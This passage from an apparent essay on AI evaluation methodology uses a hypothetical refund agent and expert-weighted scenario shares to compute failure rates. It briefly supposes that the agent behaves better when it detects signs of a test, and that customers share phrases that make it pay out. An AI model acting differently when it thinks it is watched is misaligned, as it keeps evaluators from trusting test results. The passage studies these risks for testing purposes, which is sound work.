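1. The testers describe each scenario by four features: the task, the agent's permissions, the stakes and the pressure from the user.
2. They generate conversations and put them together in sets with different mixes. Experienced refund staff see two sets at a time and choose the one that looks more like the work the agent will receive.
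3. A program infers each expert's weights from the answers, as in the landing model. Here the weights show how much each feature reduces a scenario's frequency.
4. The testers use known frequencies from an existing deployment as anchors to turn the scores into shares.
5. They test the agent on each type of scenario and calculate a weighted failure rate for each expert.

To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the task and permissions are always the same and leave out polite requests for large refunds. The agent fails if it pays money it should not have paid.

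| Scenario type | Stakes | Pressure | Failure rate in tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund, polite customer | 0 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Small refund, insistent customer | 0 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Large refund, insistent customer | 1 | 1 | 1 in 50 |

Each type gets the score

score = −(stakes weight × stakes + pressure weight × pressure),

and its share of use is proportional to 10 to the power of c × score. The two weights sum to 1. Expert A's answers give both features a weight of 1/2. Expert B's answers give stakes 1/3 and pressure 2/3, so B thinks that high stakes make a request less unusual than A does.

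The comparisons do not determine c, which sets how steeply frequency falls as the score gets lower. The testers estimate c from the shop's records. When the old agent discussed small refunds, it met one insistent customer for every ten polite ones. This ratio gives c = 2 for Expert A and c = 1.5 for Expert B. Therefore, for every 100 polite requests for small refunds, A expects one insistent request for a large refund, and B expects about three.

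| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund, polite customer | 90.1% | 88.4% |
| Small refund, insistent customer | 9.0% | 8.8% |
| Large refund, insistent customer | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| Weighted failure rate | 36 in 100,000 | 74 in 100,000 |

The testers would report a failure rate of 36 to 74 in 100,000. A plain average of the three test results would be 703 in 100,000, almost ten times the higher figure.

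Both experts put insistent requests for large refunds at less than 3% of use, but these requests cause half of the expected failures with A's weights and three quarters with B's. The testers should therefore use importance sampling, running these scenarios much more often than their share of use. If they saw 20 failures in 1,000 such runs, the true failure rate for these requests could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.1%. With A's weights, this uncertainty alone would give an overall rate of 29 to 46 in 100,000. They should report it separately from the difference between the experts, because more test runs would reduce only the sampling uncertainty.

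The anchor affects the failure rate even more than the choice of expert does. Customers have more to gain from insisting when the agent can pay them, so they will probably insist more often with the new agent than they did in the old records. If there were one insistent customer for every five polite ones, the failure rate with A's weights would rise from 36 to 89 in 100,000.

### How AI use differs from landings

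Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer could rely on physics to limit what an air taxi might do, and they had only three weights to learn. Nobody has a comparable list of features for AI use. La Malfa and colleagues compared their 15 categories of workplace risk with ten earlier classifications, and eight of the ten had nothing corresponding to operational failures.

Lists of this kind also tend to sort scenarios by what goes wrong, but a test distribution needs features that testers can see before the agent acts. Even the chemical study had this problem, because Tunctürk and colleagues grouped chemicals by the number of hazard statements in the correct answer. They note that sorting real requests would require a substitute known beforehand, such as the size of the molecule.

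Scenarios of the same type can also differ in ways that affect a model's behaviour. Starting a landing two feet higher usually changes little, but Zhao points out that rewording a task can change what a model does. The refund agent's failure rate of 1 in 50 therefore depends partly on the testers' wording, which the experts' weights for stakes and pressure don't account for.

A developer may also replace an AI model or rewrite its instructions while the expert panel is still discussing the old version. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) add in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, so its behaviour is harder to predict than that of a traditional engineered system. This makes it riskier to assume that results from tested scenarios apply to slightly different ones.

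The most serious difference is that people adapt to the system. Pilots do not look for ways to defeat collision avoidance software, but a customer who finds a phrase that makes the agent pay may post it online. If insistent requests for large refunds rose to 5% of use, the agent's failure rate would be about 117 in 100,000, well above either expert's figure. The rate would rise further if the phrase also made each attempt more likely to succeed. Zhao treats security against deliberate attacks separately from reliability in normal use. That seems right here, because attackers choose scenarios that work, and no fixed set of weights can represent that.

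A model may classify a scenario as a test even if an expert finds it plausible. The annotators for Ruan and colleagues were not always sure that the tools suited the tasks, and a model might detect the same flaw. Suppose the refund agent behaves better when it detects signs of a test, so that it fails in 1 of every 50 insistent requests for large refunds during testing but 1 in 25 in real use. The failure rate with A's weights would then be 54 in 100,000 instead of 36. Testers could use a realism win rate to look for this problem, but changing the weights would not solve it.

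### Correcting the weights after release

These objections show that expert weights will often be wrong, but a suite without them is not neutral. In the suite by Jia and colleagues, each kind of risk counts for 6.25% of the result, and nobody has suggested that real use is divided that evenly. If testers want an overall failure rate, expert weights only need to match real use better than an arbitrary quota does.

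Expert estimates can also be checked sooner for AI use than for air taxis, because records can arrive within days. The shop could first offer refunds through the agent to a small group of customers. In 1,000 conversations, Expert A expects about 9 insistent requests for large refunds and Expert B expects about 28, so the shop would soon learn from the log which expert was closer.

Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for turning such a log into a range for each share. If m of M conversations are of a given type, the estimated share lies between

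m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s),

where s sets how much influence the assumptions made before seeing the log should have. With s = 2, a log of 20 conversations that contains none of the type gives a range of 0% to 9%. A log of 1,000 that contains 25 gives 2.5% to 2.7%. The formula leaves out chance variation in the log, which would add about one percentage point on either side in the second case.

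The shop can use the same log to score the experts. If B's prediction was much closer, the shop has some reason to give B more influence when it next extends the agent's permissions. One accurate prediction could be luck, but a company that adds permissions every few months would build a record of each expert's accuracy, which nobody can do for air taxis that have yet to fly.

Experts can also repeat their estimates whenever the model, its permissions or its users change, and simulated panels make this cheap. When Lorenz and Fritz reran a study of rising sea levels with measurements published after the original panel had met, GPT-5.1's median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. After they reworded a question about ransom payments that simulated experts had misread, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. For the refund agent, a simulated panel could update the weights each month.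 Simulated experts have been less reliable on quantities, so staff could check the estimates of how often customers will try something.

Developers will be able to use records to correct the weights for common scenarios long before they can do so for rare ones, and they cannot wait for enough cases of the most serious risks to accumulate. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their account of quantitative risk modelling that there is still too little data on harm caused by AI to check such models properly.

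Touzet and colleagues found that all five sectors they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. The shop could add such a guarantee by having its payment system reject any refund above a fixed amount, whatever the agent requests. That limit would hold even if both experts were wrong about how often customers will try to exceed it.
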